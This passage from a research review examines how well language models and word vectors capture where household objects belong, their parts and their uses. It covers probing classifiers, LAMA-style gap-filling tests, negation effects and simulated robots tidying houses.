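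| RoBERTa | 0.28 |

GloVe did slightly better on the lock than on the refrigerator (0.66), so technical terms such as "stator" and "cotter pin" can't be the whole explanation. Too little training text about locks might explain BERT's result, since its training text was small, but RoBERTa, also a masked model, was trained on four times as much text as GPT-2 (160GB against 40GB) and did much worse.

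Static-BERT's vectors come from BERT, yet they gave a better score for the lock than BERT-Base's own vectors. Another possibility is that BERT has learned more about locks than a sentence like "This is a stator" reveals. But static-BERT was trained on additional text, so this is only a guess.

As with rooms, GPT-J could do some of this without a classifier. When it had to continue a sentence about each part, such as "A mattress is usually part of a", its plain probabilities scored 0.81 for the bed, close to the classifier's 0.84. For the dishwasher they scored 0.44, higher than the classifier's 0.32. But over all six objects the classifier scored 0.62 and the plain probabilities 0.42.

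### Actions

Scores for actions varied little, from 0.62 to 0.71 across all 13 models with the neural classifier. Even the Levy vectors, which came last on rooms with 0.23, reached 0.65. Henlein and Mehler think this is because the vectors learn from grammatical links, which suits verbs. A verb is linked directly to its object, while "fridge" and "kitchen" often aren't linked. Henlein and Mehler had to leave the Levy vectors out of the parts test because their vocabulary was too small.

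BERT-Base scored 0.90 for "eat" and 0.92 for "wear", but lower for the other four actions, including 0.63 for "wash with" and 0.57 for "listen to". Much of this difference comes from the answer key. For "wash with", the key gives soap and water values of 0.29 each, and nothing else more than 0.04. If the published lists are the complete key, a classifier that put all ten washing objects and nothing else in that group in every run would still score only about 0.70, because it would not distinguish soap from baking soda. The same performance would score about 0.93 for "eat" and for "wear", where the values are spread more evenly. The best classifiers in the study scored 0.67 for "wash with", 0.92 for "eat" and 0.93 for "wear", so they were already close to these limits.

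The result for "listen to" depends heavily on one word, "music", which has 0.22, while no other object has more than 0.03. But "music" and "song" are also on the list for "play", and a classifier that has to choose one action per object cannot match both lists.

This also explains why the cosine and the other untrained measures came closer to the classifiers here than on rooms. Their graded scores can vary with a graded answer key, while a perfect classifier outputs only ones and zeros.

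Henlein and Mehler found that the models are usually better at guessing the target from the source, such as the kitchen from the fridge, than the source from the target. For actions they report the reverse, with models better at guessing the object from the verb. In the pooled scores, this is true of BERT-Base, which got 0.53 for the object and 0.38 for the verb.

When each verb is scored separately, guessing the verb worked better than guessing the object for four of the six verbs in both versions of BERT, and for five of the six in RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ALBERT. With "read", for example, BERT-Base scored 0.65 for guessing the verb and 0.46 for guessing the object. Only for "wash with" did guessing the object work better in all five models. The pooled score also drops when some verbs have generally higher scores than others, which probably explains why it favoured guessing the object.

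### Are the scores just word frequency?

A model could score well just by giving common words high scores for everything. Henlein and Mehler checked for this, in the room test only, by comparing the scores of each room's ten objects with how often the words appear in Google's collection of scanned books, averaged over the last ten years of data. The classifiers seemed to depend on word frequency less than the cosine did.

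Ten objects are too few to show whether word frequency affected the scores, because distance correlation is biased upward in small samples. For two unrelated lists of ten evenly spaced values, it would be about 0.5 on average. BERT-Base's cosine scores had distance correlations of 0.40, 0.61, 0.34, 0.52 and 0.68 with word frequency in the five rooms. The average, 0.51, is about what one would expect if frequency had no effect, although a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample.

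The classifiers' lower correlations don't mean much either. If a classifier puts all ten bathroom objects in the bathroom every time, the objects' scores are identical, and the distance correlation is zero whatever the word frequencies are. All three classifiers had a correlation of exactly zero for the bathroom with fastText's vectors.

### Hiding the relation

The tests so far measure how strongly two words are associated, so Henlein and Mehler ran one more test, on BERT-Large. They named both the object and the room, or both the part and the whole, and hid the words that express the relation between them. They used Kurita and colleagues' method to score a few candidate relations.

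Henlein and Mehler take BERT's preference for "used by" between parts and wholes as a sign that it has trouble with parts, which could explain its lower scores on them. They connect this to an earlier finding that models like BERT are bad at counting parts, such as a bird's legs.

BERT-Large could have succeeded with "in" for objects and rooms without knowing which objects belong in which rooms, because "in" fits naturally between almost any object and any room. Testing for that knowledge would require wrong pairs, such as a toilet and a kitchen, to see whether the preference for "in" gets weaker. The result for parts could also depend on which candidates Henlein and Mehler included. They didn't run the test on actions or on any other model.

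### Overfitting and model size

Henlein and Mehler offer two possible explanations for the classifiers' success. The classifiers have many adjustable parameters and may be overfitting, that is, fitting accidental features of the data, or the models may contain the knowledge in a non-linear form that simple measures miss. Henlein is more definite in the abstract of his dissertation, where he writes that the better performance is "also due to overfitting".

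Leave-one-out testing rules out plain memorisation as the reason for the scores. The neural network's settings are a more likely problem. Henlein and Mehler chose them in a small search and don't mention using separate words for it. If they used the same objects for the search and the final test, the scores are somewhat too high.

The non-linear explanation doesn't fit BERT-Base very well. A linear classifier scored 0.73 on rooms, 0.45 on parts and 0.69 on actions, only 0.02 to 0.05 less than the neural one. The evidence is better for GPT-Neo, where the score for rooms rose from 0.52 with the linear classifier to 0.71 with the neural one.

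The other caveat in the paper is that the models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of their designs. GloVe was trained on 840 billion tokens and BERT on 3.3 billion words, so GloVe's lead over BERT on parts may reflect its having roughly 250 times as much training text. The contextualised models also range from 51 million parameters for ELECTRA's generator to 6 billion for GPT-J, and their vectors from 256 to 4,096 dimensions. The results show which of these ready-made models is more useful for a given relation, but they can't show that a static design stores parts better than a transformer does.

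### What became of the data

No independent group seems to have repeated the study so far. Henlein reused the room and action data in a program that turns short texts into 3D scenes. When a text mentions a kitchen, the program adds the five objects most strongly associated with kitchens in NYU Depth V2. When it mentions an activity, the program looks up the necessary objects in the WikiHow database.

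In a test with 22 participants and 21 descriptions, people clearly preferred the scenes from Henlein's program to those from an older program when the text named a room or described an action. The older program did slightly better when the text stated where things are. Henlein's program uses BERT only to analyse the sentences. Its information about what belongs in a kitchen comes directly from the labelled videos.

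## Can the models fill in the missing place, part or use?

Henlein and Mehler always gave the model a short list of rooms, wholes or actions to score. Picking the right word from the whole vocabulary is harder. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built a test of this, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They define a model as knowing a fact if it can fill in the missing word of a sentence that expresses the fact.

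### The LAMA test

LAMA's facts are mostly triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (pond, used for, fish). The everyday facts come from ConceptNet, a public database that grew out of volunteers' sentences. For each triple, Petroni and colleagues looked up a volunteer's sentence containing its subject and object, such as "A pond is for fish", and hid the object, here "fish". The model then ranked about 21,000 words for the gap and got a point only if the expected word came first. Petroni and colleagues left out answers of more than one token, which excludes places such as "living room".

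The ConceptNet part of LAMA has 11,458 facts covering 16 relations. BERT-Large's first guess was right 19.2% of the time and BERT-Base's 15.6%, while four other language models scored between 3.6% and 6.2%. Petroni and colleagues calculated that a model giving the same answer to every question about a relation could score at most 4.8%. BERT-Large scored four times that, so its answers must depend on the subject of the sentence. But it may only have learned which words occur together, as Petroni and colleagues point out for another part of LAMA.

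Accepting only one answer is harsh for many of these facts. A knife may be in a kitchen, a drawer or a shop. If all three answers are equally good and the database lists only one, a model with perfect knowledge would still be marked wrong about two times in three. Petroni and colleagues make the scoring less harsh by removing other listed answers from the ranking. If ConceptNet lists both "kitchen" and "drawer", a model that ranks "kitchen" first and "drawer" second gets the point for "drawer". But this doesn't help with good answers that are missing from the database.

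Their sample of BERT-Large's answers contains some likely victims:

| Sentence | Expected | BERT-Large's first five words |
|---|---|---|
| A pond is for ___ | fish | swimming, fishing, bathing, fish, recreation |
| You are likely to find a overflow in a ___ | drain | sewer, canal, toilet, stream, drain |

Unless ConceptNet also lists the higher-ranked words, both answers count as errors, even though people can swim in a pond and a toilet can have an overflow. So BERT-Large probably gives a sensible answer more than 19.2% of the time.

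### Separate scores for places, uses and parts

LAMA's published results combine all 16 ConceptNet relations in one figure. Loureiro and Jorge (2022) report each relation separately in *Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models*. BERT normally ranks words and pieces of words, so the answer "mouse" doesn't show which kind of mouse is meant, and a longer name such as "computer keyboard" can't fill a single gap. Their test, SenseLAMA, has BERT rank the entries of WordNet instead. WordNet is a dictionary database with separate entries for the rodent, the computer device and the timid person.

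They attached these entries to BERT-Large in three steps:

1. They took sentences in which annotators had marked the meaning of each word, and averaged BERT's vectors for each meaning. They then averaged the result with a vector for the dictionary definition.
2. These vectors combine all of BERT's layers, so they are not directly comparable to the stored vectors that BERT uses to fill gaps. Loureiro and Jorge computed both kinds of vector for ordinary words and fitted a linear map from one kind to the other.
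3. They applied the map to the vectors for about 117,000 meanings and added the results to BERT's vocabulary. BERT compares its vector for the gap with each of them, as it does with ordinary words. Loureiro and Jorge then drop the ordinary words from the ranking.

BERT's weights don't change, so the answers come from its original training and the dictionary material. For "A mouse is made of ___", the unmodified BERT predicts wood, clay and bone. If the sentence contains the dictionary entry for the computer device, the modified version predicts fluorocarbon plastic, glass and wire glass.

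The easier version of SenseLAMA has only 4,960 candidates, all common meanings. The table gives the results for the three relations, as taken from ConceptNet. In each cell, the first number is for the best overall set-up, which uses dictionary definitions both in the vectors and in front of the test sentence. The second is for a set-up with no definitions.

| Relation | Test items | First guess right | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
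|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 328 | 14.0% / 9.1% | 47.0% / 33.5% | 79.3% / 72.9% |
| Use | 162 | 7.4% / 4.3% | 36.4% / 29.0% | 75.9% / 66.0% |
| Part | 33 | 36.4% / 39.4% | 75.8% / 63.6% | 90.9% / 93.9% |

The models do far better on parts here than on places or uses, although parts were the hardest of the three relations for BERT in Henlein and Mehler's study. But 33 items is a very small sample, and the difference between 36.4% and 39.4% comes from a single sentence.

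SenseLAMA also has part-whole items from two other sources, and BERT did much worse on them. Without definitions, its first guess was right for 11.0% of 145 items from WordNet and 11.1% of 45 items from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Pooling all 223 items gives about 15%, still a little more than the 9.1% for location.

With definitions, the pooled figure for parts rises to about 31%. Some of that gain may come from BERT finding the answer in the definition rather than drawing on what it learned in training. A definition of "jaw", for example, is likely to contain the answer, "skull".

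The remaining lead for parts may come from the questions. A jaw belongs to a skull and not much else, while a knife can be in many places, so accepting only one answer lowers the score less for parts. The items also go well beyond household objects; one Wikidata example is that regulation is part of politics. Henlein and Mehler's parts included a dishwasher's pump and motor, which many other machines also have. The two studies therefore don't really contradict each other, and neither establishes a general ranking of the three relations.

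### Wrong first guess, right answer nearby

For location, the best set-up puts the expected answer first in 14% of cases and in the top 100 in 79%. A random ranking of 4,960 candidates would do so in 0.02% and 2% of cases. BERT rules out most of the vocabulary but often fails to choose the expected word from what is left.

There may be several good answers, as with the knife, but only one can be ranked first. Near-duplicates such as "glass" and "wire glass" make this worse, because the test counts them as different answers. Loureiro and Jorge therefore suggest that the top-ten score may represent BERT's performance better than the score for its first guess.

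Another possible explanation is that BERT has only recognised what kind of word belongs in the gap. After "You are likely to find a knife in a", it could list a hundred common places without knowing anything about knives. The 33 part-whole items have at most 33 different answers, so a fixed list of 100 words could include them all and score 100%. For the 162 use items, the best fixed list of 100 words would score at least 62%. BERT doesn't have such a list, but it could guess common answers like "house" or "kitchen" without knowing much about the object.

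In *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022) found that BERT-Base had the highest top-ten score of the models tested on questions about what things are made of. But it ranked "wood", "metal" and "glass" highly for more than 70% of a sample of 100 subjects, and its first answer for butter was "wood". Larger models and more training data did not get rid of the problem, which also affected GPT-3.

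Their results for location were much worse than those in SenseLAMA, with less than 20% of the answers in the top 100. They measured the share of all the answers in ConceptNet that the model found, and they didn't restrict the test to common meanings. Without that restriction, Loureiro and Jorge's scores also fall sharply. When all 117,659 meanings are candidates, the top 100 includes 46% of the expected answers for location, 39% for use and 66% for parts. A top-100 score is hard to interpret unless you know how many candidates there were and what kinds of words they included.

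BERT's answers depend to some extent on the object, as the comparison with the 4.8% limit in LAMA shows, and also on the rest of the sentence. Loureiro and Jorge tried ignoring the sentence and picking the meanings whose vectors are closest to the object's. Over all the ConceptNet relations, this method's first answer was right 3.1% of the time, compared with 10.2% when BERT filled the gap without a definition in front. For the WordNet relations, which are closer to ordinary dictionary knowledge, the method did better than BERT, with 26.1% against 21.2%.

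Top-100 scores alone are therefore weak evidence that BERT knows where a given object belongs. First guesses are more informative, because few of them would be right if BERT were only listing typical answers. They suggest that BERT has some knowledge of particular objects but would be an unreliable reference on them.

Kwon and colleagues also looked at which facts BERT gets right. They counted how often the subject and the answer appear together in a reconstruction of BERT's training text. BERT-Large was more likely to have the answer among its top 100 predictions if the two words often appeared together. Among pairs that appeared together equally often, it did worse if the subject was a common word. We would expect both results if BERT has learned how likely the answer is to appear when the subject does, which it could do without learning how the two are related.

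### Does the wording decide the score?

A model might have the knowledge and still fill in the blank incorrectly because the sentence is awkwardly worded. Petroni and colleagues found that some wordings worked better than others, and concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on a model's knowledge.

Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) support this in *How to Query Language Models?* by putting completed sentences about the same relation before the sentence with the gap. BERT-Large's top predictions for "Rodmarton is a" are "farmer" and "businessman". When "Nantmor is a village" comes first, the model gives the correct answer, "village", a probability of 75.5%. Other researchers have searched for better templates automatically.

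On ConceptNet, ten examples helped less than they did with encyclopedic facts:

| Model | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 15.9% | 17.1% |
| BERT-Large | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 21.2% | 26.5% |

The examples in the table are about subjects similar to the one being tested, so the model may sometimes copy an answer from them, as it could have done with "village". Copying can't explain much of BERT-Large's gain on ConceptNet, because ten random examples already raised its score to 21.2%. The examples may still help mainly by showing the expected form of the answer. For one encyclopedic relation, the template fits an adjective such as "Christian" while the answer key has "Christianity", and examples improved the score by up to 70 percentage points.

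The format of the question matters too. In *The Maskability Index*, Pouramini and Afsharizadeh (2026) tested T5-base after giving it a few training examples. They asked about locations and uses either with a marked gap or with a sentence to continue. With the gap, the expected words ranked 38% higher on average for location and 35% higher for use. Continuing the sentence worked better for questions about what people intend by an action, which take longer answers. Because T5 was trained largely by filling gaps, these results don't show that gaps would suit a GPT model.

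The lower-bound argument assumes that every right answer reflects knowledge, but a model can also be right because it gave a typical answer for the relation. If one wording yields "kitchen" and another "garden", it is also unclear which answer, if either, reflects knowledge. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 paraphrases for 38 factual relations and found that every model they tested was poor at giving the same answer to different wordings of a question.

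### "Birds cannot fly"

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) raises a more serious objection, that a model can give the same answer when a sentence is negated. Kassner and Schütze inserted words such as "not" into LAMA's sentences and compared the answers. BERT-Large completes both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". It gives "dog" a probability of about 90% in "A beagle is a type of ___", and still about 82% in "A beagle is not a type of ___".

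Across 2,996 ConceptNet sentences, BERT-Large's first answer was the same with and without "not" in 31.3% of cases. The two rankings of the vocabulary had an average correlation of 0.89. Any two similar sentences might produce similar rankings, so Kassner and Schütze also compared questions that share a template but have different answers, such as those about Einstein's and Newton's birthplaces. Those rankings were generally less alike than the ones with and without "not".

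They also put a misleading word in front of the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", which BERT-Large completes with "talk". They tested this on 146 ConceptNet sentences that the model had originally completed correctly. It got 83% of them wrong when the misleading word was one of its own highly ranked wrong answers, and 52% when the word was random. With 20 neutral sentences between the highly ranked wrong answer and the question, it still got 71% wrong.

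Kassner and Schütze conclude that the models mostly predict words that go with the subject and ignore the negation. Similarly, Kwon and colleagues found that models often gave the same words as synonyms and as antonyms. These results are consistent with models having learned associations, and they make it hard to argue that BERT represents "a beagle is a dog" as a claim that could be true or false.

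However, the test is less decisive about whether BERT knows where things belong. People usually deny things that somebody might have expected. "The milk is not in the fridge" is a natural sentence, so a model that predicts what people write should give "fridge" a high probability there. A repeated answer is clearly a mistake only when it makes the sentence false in general, as with the beagle. BERT-Large's first answer also changed in more than two thirds of the ConceptNet sentences, though the new answers weren't necessarily right.

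Further training can also reduce the problem without much effect on the rest. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, trained BERT and RoBERTa to distinguish the real next sentence in a text from a version with "not" added or removed. They then checked how often the models gave the original answer to a negated ConceptNet sentence, and how often they completed the ordinary sentences correctly:

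| Model | Original answer despite "not" | Ordinary sentences correct |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, before | 4.1% | 15.2% |
| BERT-Large, after | 2.3% | 14.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large, before | 4.6% | 18.3% |
| RoBERTa-Large, after | 1.9% | 18.3% |

The error rates are low even before the extra training, partly because a model that didn't know the original answer can't repeat it. Rezaei and Blanco point out that a model could also avoid these errors by answering negated sentences at random. But scores on ordinary sentences stayed stable, which suggests that handling "not" and knowing everyday facts are largely separate abilities. A model's failure with negation is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't know the facts.

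### Newer encoders

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested ModernBERT, a successor to BERT and RoBERTa, on 7,731 facts from Wikidata, covering subjects such as geography, films and sport. They turned each possible answer into a full sentence and checked whether the model gave the true one the highest score. With this method, answers can be longer than one token, and the results can be compared with those of GPT-type models.

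| Model | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 109 million | 18.1% |
| ModernBERT-Base | 149 million | 16.8% |
| BERT-Large | 335 million | 19.3% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 21.1% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 395 million | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 800 million | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 62.2% |

ModernBERT's newer design made little difference. ModernBERT-Large does slightly better than BERT-Large, while ModernBERT-Base does slightly worse than BERT-Base. The encoders are competitive with GPT-type models of similar or somewhat larger size, but they are far behind Llama-3.1-8B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

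The encoders were also badly overconfident. On average, the probability that BERT-Large gave its chosen answer differed from its accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 40 for ModernBERT-Large and only 9 for Llama-3.1-8B. When Kissling and colleagues averaged each model's confidence over five wordings, counting only those that led to the same answer, the gap shrank to 20 points for BERT-Large and 12 for ModernBERT-Large. Some of the overconfidence may come from the method. Encoders don't learn to assign a probability to a whole sentence, so the testers had to construct one by hiding one token at a time.

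ModernBERT does better after training on instructions. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, adapted ModernBERT-Large to answer questions by filling a gap. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it beat GPT-type models of similar size and scored 93% as high as a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Older encoders with less varied training data did considerably worse after the same treatment, which suggests that the newer training text made a difference. But exam questions and Wikidata facts cover the sort of thing people write down, so ModernBERT's results on them don't show whether it is any better than BERT at guessing things people rarely write down, such as where they keep their knives.

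## Do they know which room a thing belongs in?

Henlein and Mehler's answers about rooms came from labelled videos, and those in the gap-filling tests came from databases. For *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) instead asked 372 online workers where 268 kinds of object belong in a house, and then tested how well RoBERTa could predict the workers' answers.

"Where does the milk belong?" can mean several things. *Extracting common sense knowledge via triple ranking* (Jebbara, Basile and colleagues, 2016) points out that milk typically belongs in the kitchen, or more precisely in the fridge, but may also be in the living room while somebody is eating cornflakes there. A household may also have its own habits, such as keeping spare cartons in the garage. A language model could learn typical places from text, but it would need information about a particular home to learn that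 family's habits or where the milk is now.

### The Housekeep test

Each worker saw an object, a room and all the surfaces in that room, for example a salt shaker, a kitchen, and the kitchen's counter, table, sink and cabinets. The worker sorted the surfaces into those where the object would be in a tidy house, those where it might lie around in a messy one, and those where it would never be. Ten workers did this for each combination of the 268 objects and 17 types of room. A surface counts as correct if at least six of the ten put the object there in a tidy house, and a room counts as correct if it has at least one correct surface.

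People showed only what statisticians call fair to moderate agreement on about 90% of the data, even after Kant and colleagues dropped the two most deviant answers out of each ten. Agreement was lowest for things like fruit, medicine and packaged food, which some people keep in a cabinet and others on the counter or in the fridge.

The models had two tasks. One was to rank the rooms for an object. The other was to rank the surfaces within a given room, so that for a plate in the kitchen, the cabinet should come before the sink. Kant and colleagues tried two ways of getting the answers out of RoBERTa-Base:

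- Without training, they gave it sentences with a gap, such as "in a household, it is likely that you can find" the object "in the room called ___", and ranked the rooms by their probability.
- With training, they passed RoBERTa's vectors for objects and rooms through a small added network, the matching layer. It learned from the workers' answers to give an object and its correct rooms a high cosine. A second matching layer did the same for surfaces.

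They also trained matching layers on GloVe's static vectors.

The training objects came from eight broad categories, including cutlery, clothes and packaged food, and the test objects came from nine others, such as fruit, tools and toys. This test is much harder than Henlein and Mehler's leave-one-out test, in which a classifier could place the toothbrush because it had been trained on toothpaste.

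### Mean average precision

An object can have several correct rooms, so the score has to take the whole ranking into account. Suppose an apple belongs in the kitchen and the pantry, and a model ranks the kitchen first, the bathroom second and the pantry third. Precision is the share of rooms ranked so far that are correct, which is 1 at the kitchen and 2/3 at the pantry. The average of these two values, 0.83, is the average precision for apples. The mean of the average precisions over all objects is the mean average precision, which is 1 if the model always ranks the correct rooms above the incorrect ones.

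| Method | Rooms, training objects | Rooms, new objects | Surfaces, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with matching layer | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| GloVe with matching layer | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, gap in a sentence | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Random order | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

A random order does surprisingly well on rooms. Kant and colleagues explain that most objects have plenty of rooms with at least one correct surface. One can work out roughly how many. If $R$ out of $n$ rooms are correct, the expected average precision of a random ranking is

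$$\frac{1}{n}\left[H_n + \frac{R-1}{n-1}\,(n-H_n)\right], \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$$

With 17 rooms, this is 0.20 if one room is correct and 0.60 if nine are. So if the rankings covered all 17 rooms, the average test object had about nine correct rooms.

The way the workers were asked probably contributed to this. A worker asked where scissors would go in a tidy bedroom may well pick a sensible shelf, even if they would never look for scissors in a bedroom. Workers could reject every surface in the room, as the instructions suggest for a fork in a bathroom, but one acceptable shelf was enough to make the room correct. The room task therefore tests whether a model can identify rooms where an object could be kept, which is a much weaker requirement than identifying its usual room.

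### What the matching layer learned

Kant and colleagues offer only weak evidence that language models know which room an object belongs in, although they conclude that the models capture common sense about the home. The matching layer ranked the rooms perfectly for the objects it was trained on, but for new objects its ranking was only about 15% of the way from random to perfect. GloVe did just as well, so there is no sign that RoBERTa's more complex architecture helped.

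The results for surfaces are better. RoBERTa's score was about 65% of the way from random to perfect, and it was the same for new objects as for training objects, while GloVe's fell from 0.88 on training objects to 0.76 on new ones. But some of this success may have little to do with the objects, because a matching layer could score fairly well just by learning that shelves and cabinets are good places for things in general and that carpets and sofas are not. A baseline that ranks the surfaces in the same order for every object would test this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

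Other models gave similar results. With vectors from T5-Base, which has nearly twice as many parameters as RoBERTa-Base, the matching layers scored 0.68 on rooms and 0.84 on surfaces. With vectors from GPT-2, they scored 0.64 and 0.83. With RoBERTa, fruit, cosmetics and furnishings such as cushions were among the hardest new categories in both tasks.

Without training, RoBERTa did slightly worse than a random order in both tasks. This doesn't mean it knows nothing about rooms, because the method used raw probabilities, which favour common room names whatever the object, and names like "utility room" and "coffee table" don't fit well into a single gap. The poor result is consistent with SenseLAMA's finding that BERT-Large's first guess at a location was right at most 14% of the time.

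### What the errors cost a robot

Kant and colleagues then used the trained RoBERTa ranker to control a simulated robot. Each house contained seven to ten objects, of which three to five were out of place, and the robot had to find these and put them away without being told which they were. It could recognise every object and surface perfectly, so it could fail only by not finding things or by misjudging where they belong. To separate the two problems, Kant and colleagues replaced the ranker with the workers' own answers, or the exploration with a complete map. The table shows the share of objects that ended up in a correct place, for the new categories:

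| | Complete map | Robot has to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' answers | 100% | 65% |
| RoBERTa ranker | 32% | 23% |

Wrong judgements about where objects belong hurt performance more than incomplete exploration did. Even with familiar categories and a complete map, the RoBERTa ranker got only 44% of the objects right. A house is tidy only if every object is in its place, so the chance of success shrinks with each object. With four objects to move, a 44% success rate per object gives $0.44^4$, or about 4%, which matches the share of these houses that the robot tidied completely.

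The ranker scored 0.81 on surfaces when the room had already been chosen, but the robot had to choose the room itself, and it placed only 32% of the objects correctly. It also had to decide whether an object was out of place, which it did by checking whether the score for the object's current surface was above a fixed threshold. A good ranking doesn't guarantee that a single threshold works for every object. In about a quarter of the runs in one house, the robot found every misplaced object but moved none of them. In other runs, it moved objects that were already in the right place.

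When the robot used the workers' own answers and a complete map, only about 65% of the workers on average agreed with where an object ended up, so even perfect performance wouldn't satisfy everyone.

### Ranking locations before BERT

Jebbara and colleagues tried to rank locations with static vectors two years before BERT. They chose 100 household objects and 20 types of room, and had online workers rate how surprising it would be to find each object in each room. The workers rated 9% of the pairs as usual, 24% as plausible, and the rest as unusual or unexpected. These ratings are closer to the idea of a typical room than Housekeep's answer key, in which about half the rooms were correct.

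The simplest method ranked the rooms by the cosine between the object's vector and the room's. Jebbara and colleagues tried word2vec-style vectors, trained on 83 million Amazon reviews, and NASARI vectors, which are based on Wikipedia and have a separate vector for each meaning of a word. They also trained a scorer on 2,935 pairs of objects and places from labelled photographs. It replaces the cosine with

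$$f(\text{object}, \text{room}) = \tanh(v_{\text{object}}^{\top} M\, v_{\text{room}} + b)$$

where $v$ stands for the word2vec-style vectors and training adjusts the matrix $M$ and the number $b$. At the start, $M$ leaves the vectors unchanged, so the score is similar to a cosine. Training can then give more weight to whatever in the vectors distinguishes real pairs of objects and places from random ones.

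| Method | First room matches people's first | Overlap between the two top threes | Quality of whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common rooms first | 0% | 1% | 0.851 |
| Word2vec-style vectors, cosine | 35% | 40% | 0.912 |
| NASARI vectors, cosine | 39% | 38% | 0.903 |
| Trained scorer | 45% | 39% | 0.908 |

The last column is normalised discounted cumulative gain, a standard search-engine measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Listing the most common rooms first scored 0.851 without getting a single first choice right (a quirk in the frequency data made the aisle the "most common" room), so the vector methods' scores, all over 0.9, are less impressive than they sound. The first column is more informative. A random guess would be right 5% of the time, so the untrained cosine did about seven times better than chance. Training helped with the first choice but not with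 the top three.

Jebbara and colleagues argue that cosine similarity is good enough here, even though it doesn't show how two words are related, because objects and rooms are such narrow categories. If a dishwasher and a kitchen are related at all, it is probably because the dishwasher is in the kitchen. But the results with NASARI vectors show that this method can fail. The kitchen ranked first for the dishwasher (0.80), but the air shower, a chamber that blows dust off people before they enter a clean room, was a close second (0.79) and ranked first for paper towels.

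### Naming a room from the things in it

Models can also be tested in the other direction, by inferring the type of room from objects in it, such as a bed, a lamp and a dresser. *Leveraging Large (Visual) Language Models for Robot 3D Scene Understanding* reports such a test on about 1,870 rooms from scans of real buildings, with 23 possible room labels. The program put up to three objects from each room into the sentence "A room containing ... is called a ...". It then tried each label and chose the one that made the whole sentence most probable.

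Without any training, GPT-J chose the right label for 52% of the rooms in the test buildings. RoBERTa's best result was 44.5%. This version of RoBERTa was larger than the one in Housekeep and was given up to three objects per room, but its result still makes it unlikely that the Housekeep version had no useful information about where objects belong.

GPT-J's accuracy depended heavily on which objects it was given. A chair could be in almost any room, so the program chose the objects that occur in the fewest types of room. Accuracy was 52% when the program based this choice on how often each object occurred in each type of room in the scans, but 27% when it used GPT-J's own estimates instead. So GPT-J could often identify a bedroom from a bed and a dresser, but its estimates for single objects were a poor guide to which objects are informative.

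Training helped here as well. A classifier on RoBERTa's vectors reached 65.5%. However, a neural network trained on the same rooms without any language model reached 64.2%, so most of this could be learned from the scans alone. The advantage of using language shows up with unfamiliar objects. For one test, the classifier saw no descriptions that mentioned certain objects during training:

| Object left out of training | Rooms with it labelled correctly |
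|---|---|
| Bed | 83.5% |
| Toilet | 77.6% |
| Sink | 64.2% |
| Chair | 40.0% |
| Washing machine | 14.6% |

The classifier's training data included bathtubs, and RoBERTa's vectors for sentences about toilets may be similar enough to those for bathtubs that the classifier could place toilets correctly. The data included nothing closely related to washing machines. Other bathroom objects in the same sentence may also explain some of the success with toilets.

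### Asking a large model where things are

Several recent robot systems simply ask a large generative model. For example, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) describes a collection of simulated environments for training robots, for which GPT-4o answered whether each kind of object seems likely in kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms, bathrooms or elsewhere. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, use the model's probabilities as well as its answers:

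1. They ask GPT-4o to predict the location of a toaster, with the rooms listed as options A, B, C and so on.
2. They read off the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescale these so that they add up to one. Since every answer is a single letter, "living room" is no harder to score than "kitchen".
3. They do the same for surfaces.
4. The robot starts with these probabilities and tends to look in likely places first. If it looks at the kitchen counter and the toaster isn't there, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of that counter and raises the others.

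Finding one object also changes the probabilities for others. A banana makes it more likely that the apple is nearby, and a screwdriver makes it less likely. The program calculates the similarity of two objects from GPT-4o's descriptions of what people use them for.

Kim and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o's first guess was right, but they measured how much time its guesses about locations saved a robot, with and without information about similar objects. In 50 simulated six-room homes, a robot with neither took on average 1,205 seconds longer than one with both. With only the location guesses it took 248 seconds longer, and with only the information about similar objects 185 seconds longer, so either one alone gave most of the gain. In a small test with a real robot, two rooms and three surfaces, the information about similar objects cut the time from 365 seconds to 112, and adding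 the location guesses only reduced it to 100.

The simulated homes came from Housekeep, so the objects were where most people would put them. Kim and colleagues also scattered the objects at random. The robots that used Bayes' rule still found everything, because they could correct a bad first guess. A version in which GPT-4o itself revised the probabilities after each look failed in three out of five homes.

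#### Other people's habits

A model can know that bottle openers belong in the kitchen without knowing which drawer they are in. *Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman, 2025) collected photographs of 74 people's kitchens and asked those people where they keep things like bottle openers, plastic containers and painkillers. Each picture showed about 19 drawers and cabinets. Human annotators who didn't know the kitchens found the right one in only 27% to 38% of cases. GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, given written descriptions of the cabinets, got 23%, compared with 6% for random guessing.

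Models given the photograph directly scored between 1% and 8%. They had to mark the drawer with a box that matched its outline fairly closely, so they may have chosen the right drawer but drawn the box badly. GPT-4's 23% is not far below the human result, which suggests that most of its remaining errors come from differences between households, and these would limit a better language model too.

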